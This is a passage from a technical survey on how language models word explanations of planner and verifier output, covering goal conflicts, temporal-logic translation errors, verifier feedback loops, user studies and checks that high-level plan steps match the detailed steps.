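A program can compute the corrections from the conflicts, because a correction has to remove at least one goal from every conflict. Suppose the operations team wants the new database layout, uninterrupted writes and the old index. Moving to the new layout requires a pause in writes and drops the index, so the conflicts are {layout, writes} and {layout, index}. The team can give up the new layout, which resolves both conflicts, or give up both uninterrupted writes and the old index.

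### Classifying the question

Fouilhé and colleagues support six types of question, which they collected by interviewing future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company. When no plan achieves the enforced goals, the user can ask why, and the answer lists conflicts, or ask how to fix it, and the answer lists corrections. The other four types apply when there is a plan but it leaves out a goal. If the parent's current plan includes shopping and the match, the answers about cooking are:

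| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why is cooking not in the plan? | It conflicts with the match. |
| What happens if I enforce cooking? | You can no longer go to the match. |
| Can I cook? | No. |
| How can I cook? | Cancel the match. |

The last two questions are easy to confuse. A "can" question is answered on the assumption that the user wants to keep everything the plan already achieves, because the human planners who supplied sample answers never considered giving any of it up. If the parent asks "Could I find time to cook somehow?" and the model classifies this as a "can" question, the reply is simply no. That is the correct answer to a "can" question, so the parent would have no sign from it that cancelling the match is an option.

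The classifier also decides whether a message needs the planner at all. It answers "What can I ask?" directly and passes follow-up questions to the model that words the explanations. When the researchers checked 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, the system had correctly identified both the type and the subject in 91. In most of the failures, the model asked for clarification it did not need or treated a question as a follow-up when it required a new computation. Users typically noticed something was wrong and asked again.

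At that rate, a participant who asked the average of 11.4 questions would run into about one error. The error rate is probably higher for typed questions, since 61.7% of the questions in the study were suggestions that participants clicked on. If the sample had the same mix and all nine failures were typed questions, the system would have interpreted only about 76% of the typed questions correctly.

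Fixed recipes can make this step more predictable. *A Natural Language Copilot for Interactive Plan Space Exploration*, by Horn and Gnad, presents PlanCopilot, a chat interface to PlanPilot, a tool for exploring all plans up to a certain length. PlanCopilot's prompt contains recipes for common questions, each with sample phrasings, the commands to send to PlanPilot and a rule for presenting the result. Without the recipes, the model usually reached the right answer, but it worked out the commands afresh in every session and occasionally made subtle errors, such as reading a count where it needed a fraction. With the recipes, two phrasings of the same question produced the same commands.

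### Translating the subject

If a question is about a goal the system already knows, the model only has to match that goal to its name, but a new goal has to be written as a formula. Fouilhé and colleagues write goals in linear temporal logic, which can state conditions on the whole course of a plan, not only on its end. For example, "Never bring the kids shopping" becomes □¬at(kid, store), where □ means "always" and ¬ means "not".

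A language model can translate a question into a well-formed formula that means the wrong thing. Suppose an engineer asks whether the database can keep accepting writes until there is a backup. The right formula is writes-on U backup-exists, where U means "until", and the answer is yes, because the agent can back up first and stop writes afterwards. If the model instead produces □ writes-on, which means that writes always stay on, the planner will correctly find that this goal conflicts with the migration, and the engineer will hear that her request is impossible.

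One remedy is to show the user how the system understood the question. In Fouilhé and colleagues' logistics example, the system restates "deliver p2 before p0" as "p0 is not delivered to lopez until p2 is delivered to jones". This is useful, but the published prompts have the language model write the formula and the plain-language version in the same response, so the plain version may express what the user meant even when the formula does not. A program that generated the sentence from the formula would be a stricter check.

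*TRACE-CS* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024), a system that answers students' questions about their course schedules, goes further and has the student confirm the language model's reading of a question before it computes an explanation. The model extracts the courses, the semesters and whether the student wants each course in or out. For "Why not Data Structures instead of this elective?", it should mark Data Structures as in and the elective as out. Checking the reading takes little effort for a question this short, but a user could easily approve a complicated temporal formula without spotting a mistake in it.

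The asplain tool, from the Potassco group, explains the results of logic programs by finding a changed situation in which the outcome would have been different. A single negation in a question can therefore reverse what the tool must search for. "Why is Bond not poisoned?" requires a situation in which he is poisoned, and "Why is Bond poisoned?" requires one in which he is not. The prompt in Potassco's *LLM* documentation lists more than 20 question patterns to get this translation right. The tool also prints the query it used, which helps readers who know the notation.

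PlanCopilot had a similar problem with instructions. PlanPilot works with facets, actions that occur in some possible plans but not all, and a user can enforce a facet, forbid it or leave it open. With a limit of four steps, the migration has two plans, one that backs up first and one that stops writes first, so "back up at step 1" is a facet. If an engineer enforces it and later asks to lift the requirement, both plans should become available again. If the model forbids the facet by mistake, only the plan that stops writes first remains, and she might conclude that no other order works. Horn and Gnad saw this kind of confusion when a tester switched to German and the model translated parts of its own instructions.

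### Computing the answer

Once the query is correct, the symbolic program computes the answer, which language models do unreliably. To explain why cooking is not in the parent's plan, it takes the conflicts that contain only cooking and goals the plan already achieves, then removes cooking from each, leaving {M}, the match. For "How can I cook?", it takes the corrections that do not give up cooking and removes any goals the plan already fails to achieve, which again leaves {M}. If a correction becomes empty, the user can add the new goal without losing any that the plan already achieves.

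Computing the conflicts and corrections can be slow, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of goals. The main task in the study had 19 goals, 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. Fouilhé and colleagues computed all the conflicts and corrections in advance, which is possible only when the goals are fixed. If users could add goals during the conversation, they would have to wait while the system recomputed them.

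A set of conflicting goals also does not include the reason for the conflict. The set {C, M} shows that the parent cannot both cook and go to the match, but it leaves out that both happen in the evening. A language model may well add its own reason, and nothing in the computed answer would support or contradict it.

TRACE-CS avoids this gap because it looks for conflicts between rules. It encodes degree requirements, prerequisites and credit limits as a set of logical clauses KB. Suppose a statement φ, such as "this course cannot go in semester 5", follows from these rules. An explanation of φ is then a minimal set of clauses ε ⊆ KB from which φ follows. Minimal means that φ would no longer follow if any clause were removed from ε, though another explanation may have fewer clauses. A solver finds such a set, and TRACE-CS can then report that a prerequisite is missing.

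Other planners produce only estimates. Monte Carlo tree search simulates actions, stores the results in a tree and runs more simulations on the branches that look promising. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an explainer for a search that assigns vehicles to passengers who request trips. A language model sorts questions about a particular decision into 26 types and translates each question into variables and logical statements, which a program evaluates on the search tree. Some questions need one value from a single node, and others need an average over many nodes. The most demanding questions require comparing two branches using computation tree logic, which can state that something holds on every future path or on at least one.

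These statements accurately describe the search tree, so they are useful evidence of how the planner made its choice. Whether they also describe real traffic accurately depends on the simulator and on how often the search visited the relevant branches. An estimate from three simulated trips deserves less weight than one from three thousand, so the explanation should include the number of trips.

Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, object that developers must write the logical constraints by hand and update them whenever the problem changes. Their system sorts questions into categories but lets the language model explain directly from visit counts, value estimates and risk information. If the tree has too little evidence, the system extends the tree with new simulations. This approach makes the explainer easier to move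 to a new problem, but the language model also has to draw the conclusions that a logic checker would have drawn. The new simulations may show that the rejected action was worse, but they ran after the planner had chosen, so they cannot be part of the reason for its choice.

### Choosing among several correct answers

With 224 conflicts, a complete answer would be too long to read, so the system has to choose which ones to mention. Fouilhé and colleagues let the language model choose, guided by examples in its prompt. Choosing the shortest answer is a common alternative, but it can give bad advice. In the migration example, the smallest correction is to give up the new layout, which was the purpose of the job.

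The best choice depends on what the user values, and in the study only the participants knew this. Each goal was worth a number of points, and participants aimed to collect as many points as possible. The best solution, worth 27 points, gave up six goals, including the parent's drink with friends, which was one of the five highest-valued goals. The system could accurately report which goals prevented others from being met, but it could not determine which were worth giving up, so its prompt instructs the model to leave that decision to the user. An answer that presents only some of the options should at least mention that others exist, since a parent who hears "cancel the match" may think it is the only option.

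Asplain lets the developer define the selection rule as a score to minimize. In Potassco's *James Bond* example, Bond is careful and has taken an antidote. Contact with a toxin poisons him, and so does drinking a martini without the antidote, but he cannot be poisoned if he was careful. Two options get him poisoned by changing two facts. The first removes his carefulness and adds contact with the toxin. The second removes his carefulness and the antidote and lets him drink. A second score breaks the tie by counting how many facts differ in the resulting situation. The first option differs from the original in three facts and the second in four, so asplain reports the toxin and leaves out the martini, which is what the story is about.

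When a rule is simple arithmetic, a program should apply it. Horn and Gnad asked participants to find the facet that would leave the most solutions, and the copilot sometimes chose the wrong one, although PlanPilot had returned all the figures. They suspect that the model used a rough heuristic instead of looking for the maximum. One of their recipes fits a user's preferred actions into a plan by repeatedly adding the one that leaves the most facets open. Like the greedy method for several foils, this can miss the best combination.

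### Putting the answer into words

The sample output in asplain's documentation contains a wording error. For the Bond question, the solver removed the fact that Bond was careful and added contact with the toxin. GPT-4o's explanation ends with the claim that he gets poisoned "regardless of taking the antidote or being careful". The claim is right about the antidote but wrong about being careful, because the rules do not allow a careful Bond to be poisoned. Potassco's *Contrastive Explanation Graph* page gives the correct reading of the same result, that he would be poisoned if he had not been careful and had been in contact with a toxin.

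The material that guides the model contains errors too. In the worked example in asplain's prompt, Gabriel goes to prison for driving drunk. In the changed situation he still drinks but no longer drives, yet according to the sample explanation he should not have had alcohol. In the same example, the rule that sends punished people to prison is labeled "is innocent since they were not punished". The solver does not use these labels, so its proof remains valid, but a language model that relies on them can produce a false explanation of a correct proof. Developers should check the labels and sample explanations as carefully as the rules.

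Combining several answers into one can also cause errors. In Fouilhé and colleagues' system, "Can I enforce any other goals?" becomes a separate query for each remaining goal. If the parent has planned only shopping, the planner finds that cooking can be added and that the match can be added, but the plan can't include both. The reply "Yes, you can add cooking and the match" would therefore be false. The suggestion feature often offered this question and participants often picked it, so the wording of the reply matters. The system would need one more query, testing both goals together, before it could reply that both can be added.

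Numbers are easier to check. In one case in Horn and Gnad's logs, the copilot reported a figure that did not match PlanPilot's output. They propose repeating important queries and comparing the results, or making the model quote PlanPilot's fields word for word. A program could also insert the numbers into the text, so that the model writes only the words around them.

Shortening an explanation makes it harder to verify. *Blending Ontologies and Language Models to Generate Sound and Natural Robot Explanations* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) compares runs of a task in which a robot and a person inspect metal cases. The robot stores its experiences in an ontology, a formal vocabulary with rules for drawing conclusions. An existing algorithm turns the comparison of two runs into a long narrative, which a language model then condenses. At the three levels of detail, the explanations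 were 33%, 86% and 93% shorter than the narratives. At the most detailed level, an average narrative would take about 12 minutes to listen to, while the condensed version takes 55 seconds.

The evidence that the short versions are still accurate is that their cosine similarity to the full versions is above 0.7. This score measures how close two texts are in overall meaning, so a summary could call the wrong run more expensive and still score well. There was no user study.

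The meaning of some words also depends on a choice the developers made. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, a longer paper on the same system, explains how the robot decides that a run was typical. For each property, such as cost, the robot finds the shortest interval that contains a chosen share of past values, and a run is typical only if all its properties fall within their intervals. Suppose five past runs cost 6, 7, 7, 7 and 12. If the share is 80%, the interval is 6 to 7 and the run that cost 12 is atypical. If the share is 100%, every run is typical. A listener who hears that a run was "atypical" cannot tell which share the developers used.

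The systems differ most in how they check the question and the final text:

| System | What computes the answer | Check on the question | Evidence that the wording is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fouilhé and colleagues | Planner and conflict search | The user sees how the system read it | None |
| PlanCopilot | PlanPilot | Fixed recipes for common questions | Errors noted in logs |
| TRACE-CS | Logic solver | The user confirms the reading | Researchers judged 550 answers |
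| An and colleagues | Logic checks on a search tree | None described | Automatic scores on 620 questions |
| asplain | Logic solver | The tool prints the formal query | None, and the sample output has an error |
| Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues | Ontology rules | Not needed, as it compares two given runs | Text similarity |

The automatic scores for the tree search explainer show that correct evidence does not ensure a correct text. When the explainer used a GPT model, 72.1% of its answers passed a factual consistency test on the stricter of two settings, compared with 42.3% for GPT-4o alone. This is a large improvement, but more than a quarter of the answers still failed. Some of these failures may be errors by the test, which is itself a trained model.

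Giving the reader the evidence along with the text also helps. *Aurora* (2026), another course advisor, attaches the database query that produced the candidate courses, the proof trace that validated them and the passages the language model received. An academic adviser could use these to tell whether an error came from the data, the rules or the wording. Most students probably would not read a proof trace, so the evidence mainly helps the people who maintain or audit the system.

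### Follow-up questions

In a conversation, the user can ask for what an answer left out. Eifler and Fouilhé give an example in *IPEXCO*, the platform used for the 131-person study. A user asks for the conflicts in a shopping and sports schedule and receives three. She asks whether one goal is involved in all of them, and the model names the delivery of groceries to grandma. She then asks whether removing that goal is enough to make the task solvable, and the model agrees that it is.

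That conclusion is valid if the three conflicts are the only ones, since removing the goal they share then resolves every conflict. If the model had shown three out of 224, the same reasoning would fail if any of the other 221 didn't include the grocery delivery. The system sends follow-up questions to the wording model without calling the planner again, so the model has to keep track of whether its earlier answer listed every conflict. The model also receives the corrections along with the conflicts, in case the user asks a "how" question. A program could therefore confirm the conclusion by checking whether the grocery delivery on its own is one of the corrections.

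Follow-up questions also depend on context. An earlier workshop paper, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues' *Conversational Goal-Conflict Explanations in Planning via Multi-Agent LLMs*, gives the example of a user who asks "Why don't you deliver package P0?" and then "Can you enforce it?" The translator needs the first question to interpret "it" in the second. To keep old facts out of new answers, the system uses a separate conversation history for each set of enforced goals. But the user may refer to a plan from two steps earlier that is no longer in the model's context.

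Half of the conversations in the study ended after one question and one answer. The average was 4.3 turns, so a minority of users went on much longer, and they relied most on the part of the pipeline with the fewest checks.

### What the user studies measured

Fouilhé and colleagues gave 66 participants the language-model interface and 65 an interface with fixed questions and template answers. Both interfaces used the same conflicts and corrections. Participants had 15 minutes to find the combination of goals worth the most points. They could see which goals each plan achieved but not the plan itself, so they had to rely heavily on the explanations.

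| | Language model | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (maximum 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Participants who reached 27 | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Average time in minutes | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant. Participants with the language model asked half as many questions. However, a single question could trigger many queries, and their questions corresponded to 41.7 queries on average. They also rated the explanation interface significantly more helpful on two questionnaire items.

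Within the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), while the template group showed no such relationship. Fouilhé and colleagues see this as a sign that people benefit more from the conversational interface when they use it actively. It could also be that more capable participants wrote more questions, whereas clicking through templates took so little effort that the number of clicks was unrelated to ability.

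The researchers did not measure whether the worded explanations were correct, which they considered outside the study's scope. If a false explanation caused a participant to lose points, they would see only a low score. Higher helpfulness ratings therefore don't show whether participants were right to trust the explanations.

Horn and Gnad's study of PlanCopilot had clearer results but only ten participants, all new to planning. Each worked through the same 12 block-stacking tasks with both PlanCopilot and the original PlanPilot, which requires typed commands. On average, they solved all 12 tasks in 16:12 minutes with PlanCopilot, compared with 9.5 tasks in 45:07 minutes with PlanPilot. Half the group started with each tool, and everyone was faster with PlanCopilot whichever they used first. Two participants still preferred PlanPilot because it responded faster and its output was more compact.

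The failures with PlanPilot came from syntax errors and crashes, so the study shows that novices work better in plain language than with a difficult command syntax. It does not show how much the symbolic program contributed, because no group used a language model alone. Horn and Gnad call a comparison with such a group the most important addition for a longer paper.

Vasileiou and Yeoh compared TRACE-CS with GPT-4.1 on 550 questions about course schedules. They gave GPT-4.1 the schedule, the course descriptions, all the rules and a few sample explanations. They judged the answers themselves, and rated all of TRACE-CS's answers correct and 54.1% of GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 62.0% on questions about one course to 46.5% on questions about six. It also wrote about twice as many words, often listing most of the applicable rules instead of the few that caused the problem, but it took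 4.3 seconds per answer, compared with 14.7 for TRACE-CS. Vasileiou and Yeoh expect newer models and better prompts to narrow the accuracy gap. They also generated the questions themselves, so the evaluation did not test how well TRACE-CS's parser handles questions as students would phrase them.

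## Building explanations from what a verifier reports

For many tasks, no planner can compute the plan, but a program called a verifier can check one. A language model can then draft a plan and revise it until it passes the verifier. The verifier reports why it rejected each draft, and an explanation can draw on those reasons.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position: LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argued for this design on the grounds that language models can neither plan nor check plans on their own, but are good at suggesting candidates. In an LLM-Modulo system, hard critics check each candidate for correctness, such as whether every action can run or whether a trip stays within budget, while soft critics judge style and preferences. The system releases a plan only when all the hard critics accept it. Otherwise, a controller combines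 the critics' objections into a new prompt and the model tries again.

For a task model in PDDL, the hard critic can be VAL, the standard plan validator. VAL runs the plan through the task model one action at a time. If an action can't run, VAL reports the action and its unmet preconditions. If every action runs but the final state doesn't satisfy the goal, VAL reports that. The system can pass these details to the language model or report only that the plan is wrong.

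GPT-4 alone solved about a third of the block-stacking problems. With feedback from VAL, it solved 82% within 15 rounds.

### Turning rejected drafts into reasons

For the database migration, the record of drafts might look like this:

| Draft | Plan | Verifier's report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop writes, migrate, resume writes | Step 2 cannot run: there is no backup |
| 2 | Back up, migrate | Step 2 cannot run: writes are on |
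| 3 | Back up, stop writes, migrate, resume writes | Every step runs and the goal holds |

A program can fill in a template from this record: "The plan includes a backup because migration cannot run without one. It disables writes because migration cannot run while they are enabled." Both reasons come from the verifier, so the language model doesn't have to supply any.

The record contains no reason for the last step, `resume-writes`, because no draft failed for lack of it. A program can find the reason by deleting the step and running the verifier again. Without `resume-writes`, every remaining action still runs, but writes are off at the end and the goal requires them on. Testing every step this way takes one verifier run per step and also finds unnecessary steps. If the plan made two backups, for example, it would still pass without the second.

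The wording needs care because VAL stops at the first action that fails. Suppose draft 1 had also left out `resume-writes`. VAL would have reported the missing backup and never reached the unmet goal. "This draft failed because it had no backup" would be true, but an engineer might wrongly conclude that adding a backup would have fixed the draft.

### What the record leaves open

The record shows that the final plan passed certain checks and that other drafts failed them, but not that the final plan is the best one. Drafts 1 and 2 had costs of 6 and 4, lower than the final plan's 7, and although both failed, another plan with a cost below 7 might pass. A plan with a redundant second backup would also have passed, at a cost of 8. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) had to run an optimal planner as well as VAL to find out whether valid plans were as short as possible.

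A valid plan can still be noticeably worse than the alternatives. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) compared plans written by language models with plans found by search. On tasks where the language model never produced an invalid plan, search still scored 9.8 points higher. In scenarios where one step depends on the state left by another, much of the gap came from plans that passed validation but had extra or misordered steps.

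A run of failures doesn't prove that a task is impossible. If the team asks the agent to migrate while writes stay on throughout, no plan exists, and the verifier will reject every draft until the budget runs out. The agent can then report that it found no plan, but it needs a planner or a proof to claim that none exists.

Language models rarely recognise unsolvable tasks unaided. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gave four older language models tasks in plain language and checked their actions against hidden PDDL models. The language models recognised that a task was unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts.

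The checks may also miss something the user cares about. VAL would accept a stale backup, for example, because the migration model doesn't include a backup's age. Kambhampati and colleagues compare their critics to the reviewers in NASA mission planning, who can at best certify that they have no objection from their own perspective. An explanation should therefore name the checks, as in "the plan passed checks on backups, writes and the final layout", instead of saying that the plan is safe, which the checks don't establish.

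Finally, the record does not show why the model wrote the plan. The agent added a backup after the verifier rejected the draft without one, but the model might have included a backup on its second attempt anyway.

### How much the feedback mattered in 2024

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this possibility with GPT-4 on 100 problems from each of four domains: the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24, graph colouring, block stacking (Blocksworld) and a version of Blocksworld with disguised names. Each feedback loop ran for up to 15 rounds.

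| | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Verifier says only "wrong" | Verifier gives first error | Same prompt, up to 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

In the last column, GPT-4 received the original prompt every time, with no feedback on failed attempts, and a verifier picked out any correct answer. In graph colouring and disguised Blocksworld, this worked about as well as giving feedback. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from having enough guesses and a reliable verifier.

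The results from ordinary Blocksworld fit that conclusion less well. Naming the first error raised the success rate from 60% to 87%, so the content of the feedback probably influenced the revisions. But to show that the feedback caused any one successful revision, a tester would have to repeat that revision many times with and without the verifier's reason, much like the runbook test for the migration agent.

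The results for self-checking were mostly poor because GPT-4 was an unreliable judge. In graph colouring, it rejected 113 of 118 correct answers. In Blocksworld, it accepted 64 of 345 wrong plans and rejected 24 of 155 correct ones, so about a third of the 195 plans it accepted were wrong. That share depends on the mix of correct and wrong plans in the test, but an explanation that said these plans had "passed a check" would have given users false confidence.

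### Whether the case for outside verifiers still holds

Newer results contradict both of the 2024 claims about what language models cannot do. On self-checking, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro criticise each of its Blocksworld plans five times and take a majority vote. This raised its success rate from 49.8% to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with a verifier in the loop.

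Their method has the model imitate a validator by looking up each action's preconditions, checking whether they hold and writing out the resulting state. Up to ten rounds of this critique and revision raised the success rate on problems with up to seven blocks from about 56% to 79.5%, even without the majority vote. A prompt that just asked the model to evaluate the plan carefully raised it only to 57.5%.

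Most of the remaining mistakes were wrong plans that the model accepted, the more harmful kind of mistake for a user who relies on the verdict. The gap between self-checking and a real verifier was also larger on some other problem sets, such as the test set with up to seven blocks, where self-checking reached 79.5% and the verifier 92.7%.

Bohnet and colleagues argue that verifiers are unavailable for most planning tasks of interest. This objection is fair when the rules exist only in prose. In their main experiments, however, the critique prompt included the full PDDL definition of the actions, and anyone who has that definition can run VAL on it.

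The claim that language models cannot plan has held up less well. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which now includes a model from 2026, compares language models with planners on 360 new tasks in eight domains. The tasks were much harder than the usual tests, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. The planners had 30 minutes per task, and each language model had one attempt, without tools.

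| | Tasks solved | With disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (standard planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Disguising the names of actions and objects makes no difference to a planner, but it removes clues that a language model can use. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks with the names disguised, although its reasoning showed that it had recognised four of the eight domains from their structure. Its performance also varied by domain. It solved 44 of 45 sandwich-making tasks, compared with 31 for the best planner on that domain, but only 16 of 45 planetary rover tasks, compared with 34 for LAMA.

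These results greatly weaken the argument that language models need a verifier because they cannot plan, but a verifier is still needed to show whether a particular plan is valid. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 tasks. When a planner fails, it normally returns no plan, but a language model can return an invalid plan that looks just like its valid ones. Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to check which plans were valid. A user who wants an explanation of one plan needs evidence about that plan, which a model's average success rate doesn't provide. The tests also accepted any valid plan, so they do not support claims that a plan is the shortest or otherwise optimal.

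A critic that uses the same model as the agent may add little if it has no new information. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues added a critic to an agent that acted one step at a time, where an action with an unmet precondition ended the attempt. Such actions ended 67% of attempts on solvable tasks without the critic and 66% with it. The share of attempts that ran out of budget rose from 0.6% to 15%, because each rejected proposal used up a call. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions, so the figures may not apply to current models. However, the critic saw only the history the agent had already seen and could not query the state, a limitation that would apply to any model.

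Better planners leave fewer rejected drafts to explain a plan with. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, 23% of planning turns with gpt-oss-20b still ended in an invalid plan after one repair, compared with 4% for GPT-5 mini. When a strong model's first draft passes, as it often will, the program has to produce the failures itself, by deleting steps from the plan or testing alternatives that a user is likely to suggest.

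Researchers also use verifiers in training. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) uses VAL's verdict as a reward, so that the language model learns to write plans that pass. If a task model omits something important, this training could teach the language model to ignore it too.

### Choosing a check

A builder who has no complete task model can still use other checks, each of which misses different things:

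| Check | In the migration example | What it covers | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal validator | VAL and the PDDL task model | Every stated precondition and the goal | Misses what the task model omits, such as backup freshness |
| Code tests | Scripts that inspect the database after a trial run | Whatever someone wrote a test for | Passes if nobody tested for the old index |
| Simulator | A trial migration on a copy of the database | Effects nobody listed, in the situations it runs | Behaves differently from the real system, for example because it has no live traffic |
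| Second language model | A model reads the plan and the runbook | Rules and preferences written in prose | Accepts a wrong plan and gives a plausible reason |

Kambhampati and colleagues allow the first three as hard critics and limit language models to soft ones. They also note that someone has to write the simulator. Language models can help with this work. In a travel-planning study, they wrote the code for critics that checked constraints such as the budget, and the full loop performed about six times as well as the baselines. Someone still has to review such code, because a model that misinterprets a requirement may write a test with the same mistake.

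The type of check also limits which claims an explanation can include. If live migration fails in a trial run, the explanation can include the failure and the step where it happened. If the migration succeeds, the explanation can include only that it worked in that trial, because it might have failed if writes had arrived at a different moment.

A second language model is more useful for choosing between plans that have already passed the hard checks. *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that language models struggled to produce correct plans but were much better at comparing candidates. An explanation can report such a comparison as the model's preference, separately from the verified facts.

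### Letting users set the rules

Users often have requirements that no developer has written down. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) lets people state them in ordinary language. GPT-4 drafts a plan while a rule translator extracts the rules from the user's request and writes them in linear temporal logic. The system translates each rule back into English, and the user ticks the correct ones or asks for a new version. Sliders set how strictly each rule applies. A model checker, a program that examines every state a system can reach, then tests the plan and reports the broken rules to the user and the language model. The loop runs up to three times before the user has to adjust something.

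Twelve people tried the system on two of three tasks: cooking for a dinner party, scheduling a week, and escorting a family to a counselling room without leaving certain members alone together. They compared the full system with three reduced versions. They rated the full system significantly higher for output quality, usefulness and satisfaction than both the version without the rule translator and the version with none of the three features. Removing only the sliders significantly reduced the usefulness rating.

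In the interviews, seven participants said that the reports of broken rules showed them what the system had missed or misread, which helped them revise their prompts and rules. One learned from a proposed plan that a family member could go back to the waiting room, which became part of the solution. Six participants raised the sliders for rules that the model kept breaking.

Without the rule translator, five people gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misread their rules and they could not correct it. Four did not understand what a given slider percentage would do. Ten wanted the system to suggest a fix as well as name the broken rule, and three disliked re-entering all their instructions to change one rule.

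VeriPlan picks the rules to check at random, and is less likely to pick those with lower slider settings. In the counselling task, hospital safety protocols require an escort for every family member. One participant set this rule to 70% because they wanted to negotiate. The model checker could then skip the rule in some rounds and find no violation. An explanation of the result should therefore list the rules that the checker tested in that round.

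Lee and colleagues measured participants' opinions of the plans but did not report how many plans were correct or how many mistranslated rules participants approved. The study therefore supports giving users control over the rules, but does not show how well users can check the translations.

### A correct check of the wrong rule

Suppose the operations team adds a rule to keep the backup fresh: "Back up only after writes have stopped." In linear temporal logic, this is

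¬backup-exists U ¬writes-on,

which means that there is no backup until writes are off. The language model reverses the order and produces

writes-on U backup-exists,

which means that writes stay on until there is a backup.

The agent's first draft stops writes, backs up, migrates and resumes writes, as the team wanted. The verifier rejects it because writes stop before a backup exists. The second draft backs up first and passes. The agent then explains: "I made the backup before stopping writes because your rules require it. A draft that stopped writes first failed this check."

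The explanation attributes to the team the opposite of the rule they gave, and the backup may now miss data. The verifier still applied the formula correctly, the order of the steps will match the execution record, and the explanation cites a rejected alternative. More evidence of this kind would not help, because every check uses the reversed rule.

Even examples written to guide a translator can contain such errors. One template in the VeriPlan paper is for a robot that keeps cleaning until it has finished or its battery dies. The printed formula has "the battery is not dead" where it should have "the battery is dead", so a robot that stopped halfway with plenty of charge would satisfy it. Another template is meant to forbid browning meatballs before mixing the ingredients. The printed formula applies this condition again at every moment, so if mixing is a step that ends, it also forbids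 browning the meatballs afterwards. These may be printing errors that were absent from the running system, but they are easy to overlook.

The plan can also change when it is translated into a formal model. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) used language models to convert plans into formal models for a model checker. The verdict on whether a plan was valid was correct 95.89% of the time with GPT-5 and about 52% of the time with GPT-4o. However, some of GPT-5's formal models passed verification without fully capturing the intended meaning of the original plan, so what had been verified differed from the plan the user would read.

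Translating the backup rule back into English might not reveal the reversal, because the language model could write what the team meant instead of what the rule requires. Examples test the rule more directly. A program could run both orders through the verifier and show the team the results: "Back up, then stop writes: allowed. Stop writes, then back up: not allowed." An engineer who cannot read temporal logic would still see that the rule is backwards.

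## Checking that general steps match the detailed steps beneath them

A verifier checks the detailed steps that an agent plans to run. Users often see a shorter outline of general steps, which they can expand to read the details. A user who never expands them relies entirely on the general steps, which can misdescribe the plan even when every detailed step is valid.

For the migration, an agent might show this outline:

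| General step | Detailed steps |
|---|---|
| Protect the data | Back up to the server's disk |
| Upgrade | Stop writes, migrate, resume writes |

If migrating wipes the server's disk, a verifier still accepts the plan, because `migrate` requires a backup only when it starts, and one exists at that point. But the migration then deletes the backup, so if the team later finds that the new tables are corrupt, it has nothing to restore from.

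### Three tests for a general step

Refinement consistency is the property that the detailed steps under a general step achieve what that step claims and undo nothing the other steps need. To test for it, a builder has to write down two things about each general step g: pre(g), the conditions it needs before it starts, and eff(g), the facts that should hold when it ends. The tests are:

- Effect: after the detailed steps have run, every fact in eff(g) holds.
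- Start: the detailed steps can run from every state in which pre(g) holds.
- Protection: if a step establishes a fact that a later step or the goal relies on, no step in between makes that fact false.

"Protect the data" would fail the effect test if the only step beneath it confirmed that the nightly backup job was enabled, because the job could be enabled and still have failed last night. "Upgrade" would fail the start test if it stated no conditions, because `migrate` needs a backup. An engineer relying on those conditions might run "Upgrade" on its own and see it stop halfway, with writes off.

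The protection test catches the wiped disk only if something in the task model relies on the backup after the migration. Nothing in the original model does, since the goal is only that the new layout is in place and writes are on. Most people would take "protect the data" to cover the upgrade and some time after it, which the builder can express by adding `backup-exists` to the goal. The plan then fails, and backing up to remote storage instead fixes it.

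The start test is strict because it covers every state that the general step allows. This is worthwhile if the agent will reuse the step in other plans. For a single run, the builder can just check the state in which the step is due to start.

### What planning theory guarantees

Planning researchers studied the fit between general and detailed plans because it affects how fast a planner works. A planner can solve a simplified problem first and then fill in the details, which under ideal conditions reduces the search from exponential to linear in the length of the plan. The speedup disappears if the planner has to keep changing the simple plan to fit the details.

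A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever the full problem has a solution, the planner can fill in the details of every abstract plan without returning to a more general level. Bacchus and Yang (1991) described this property in *The Downward Refinement Property* and gave sufficient conditions for it that a program can check in polynomial time.

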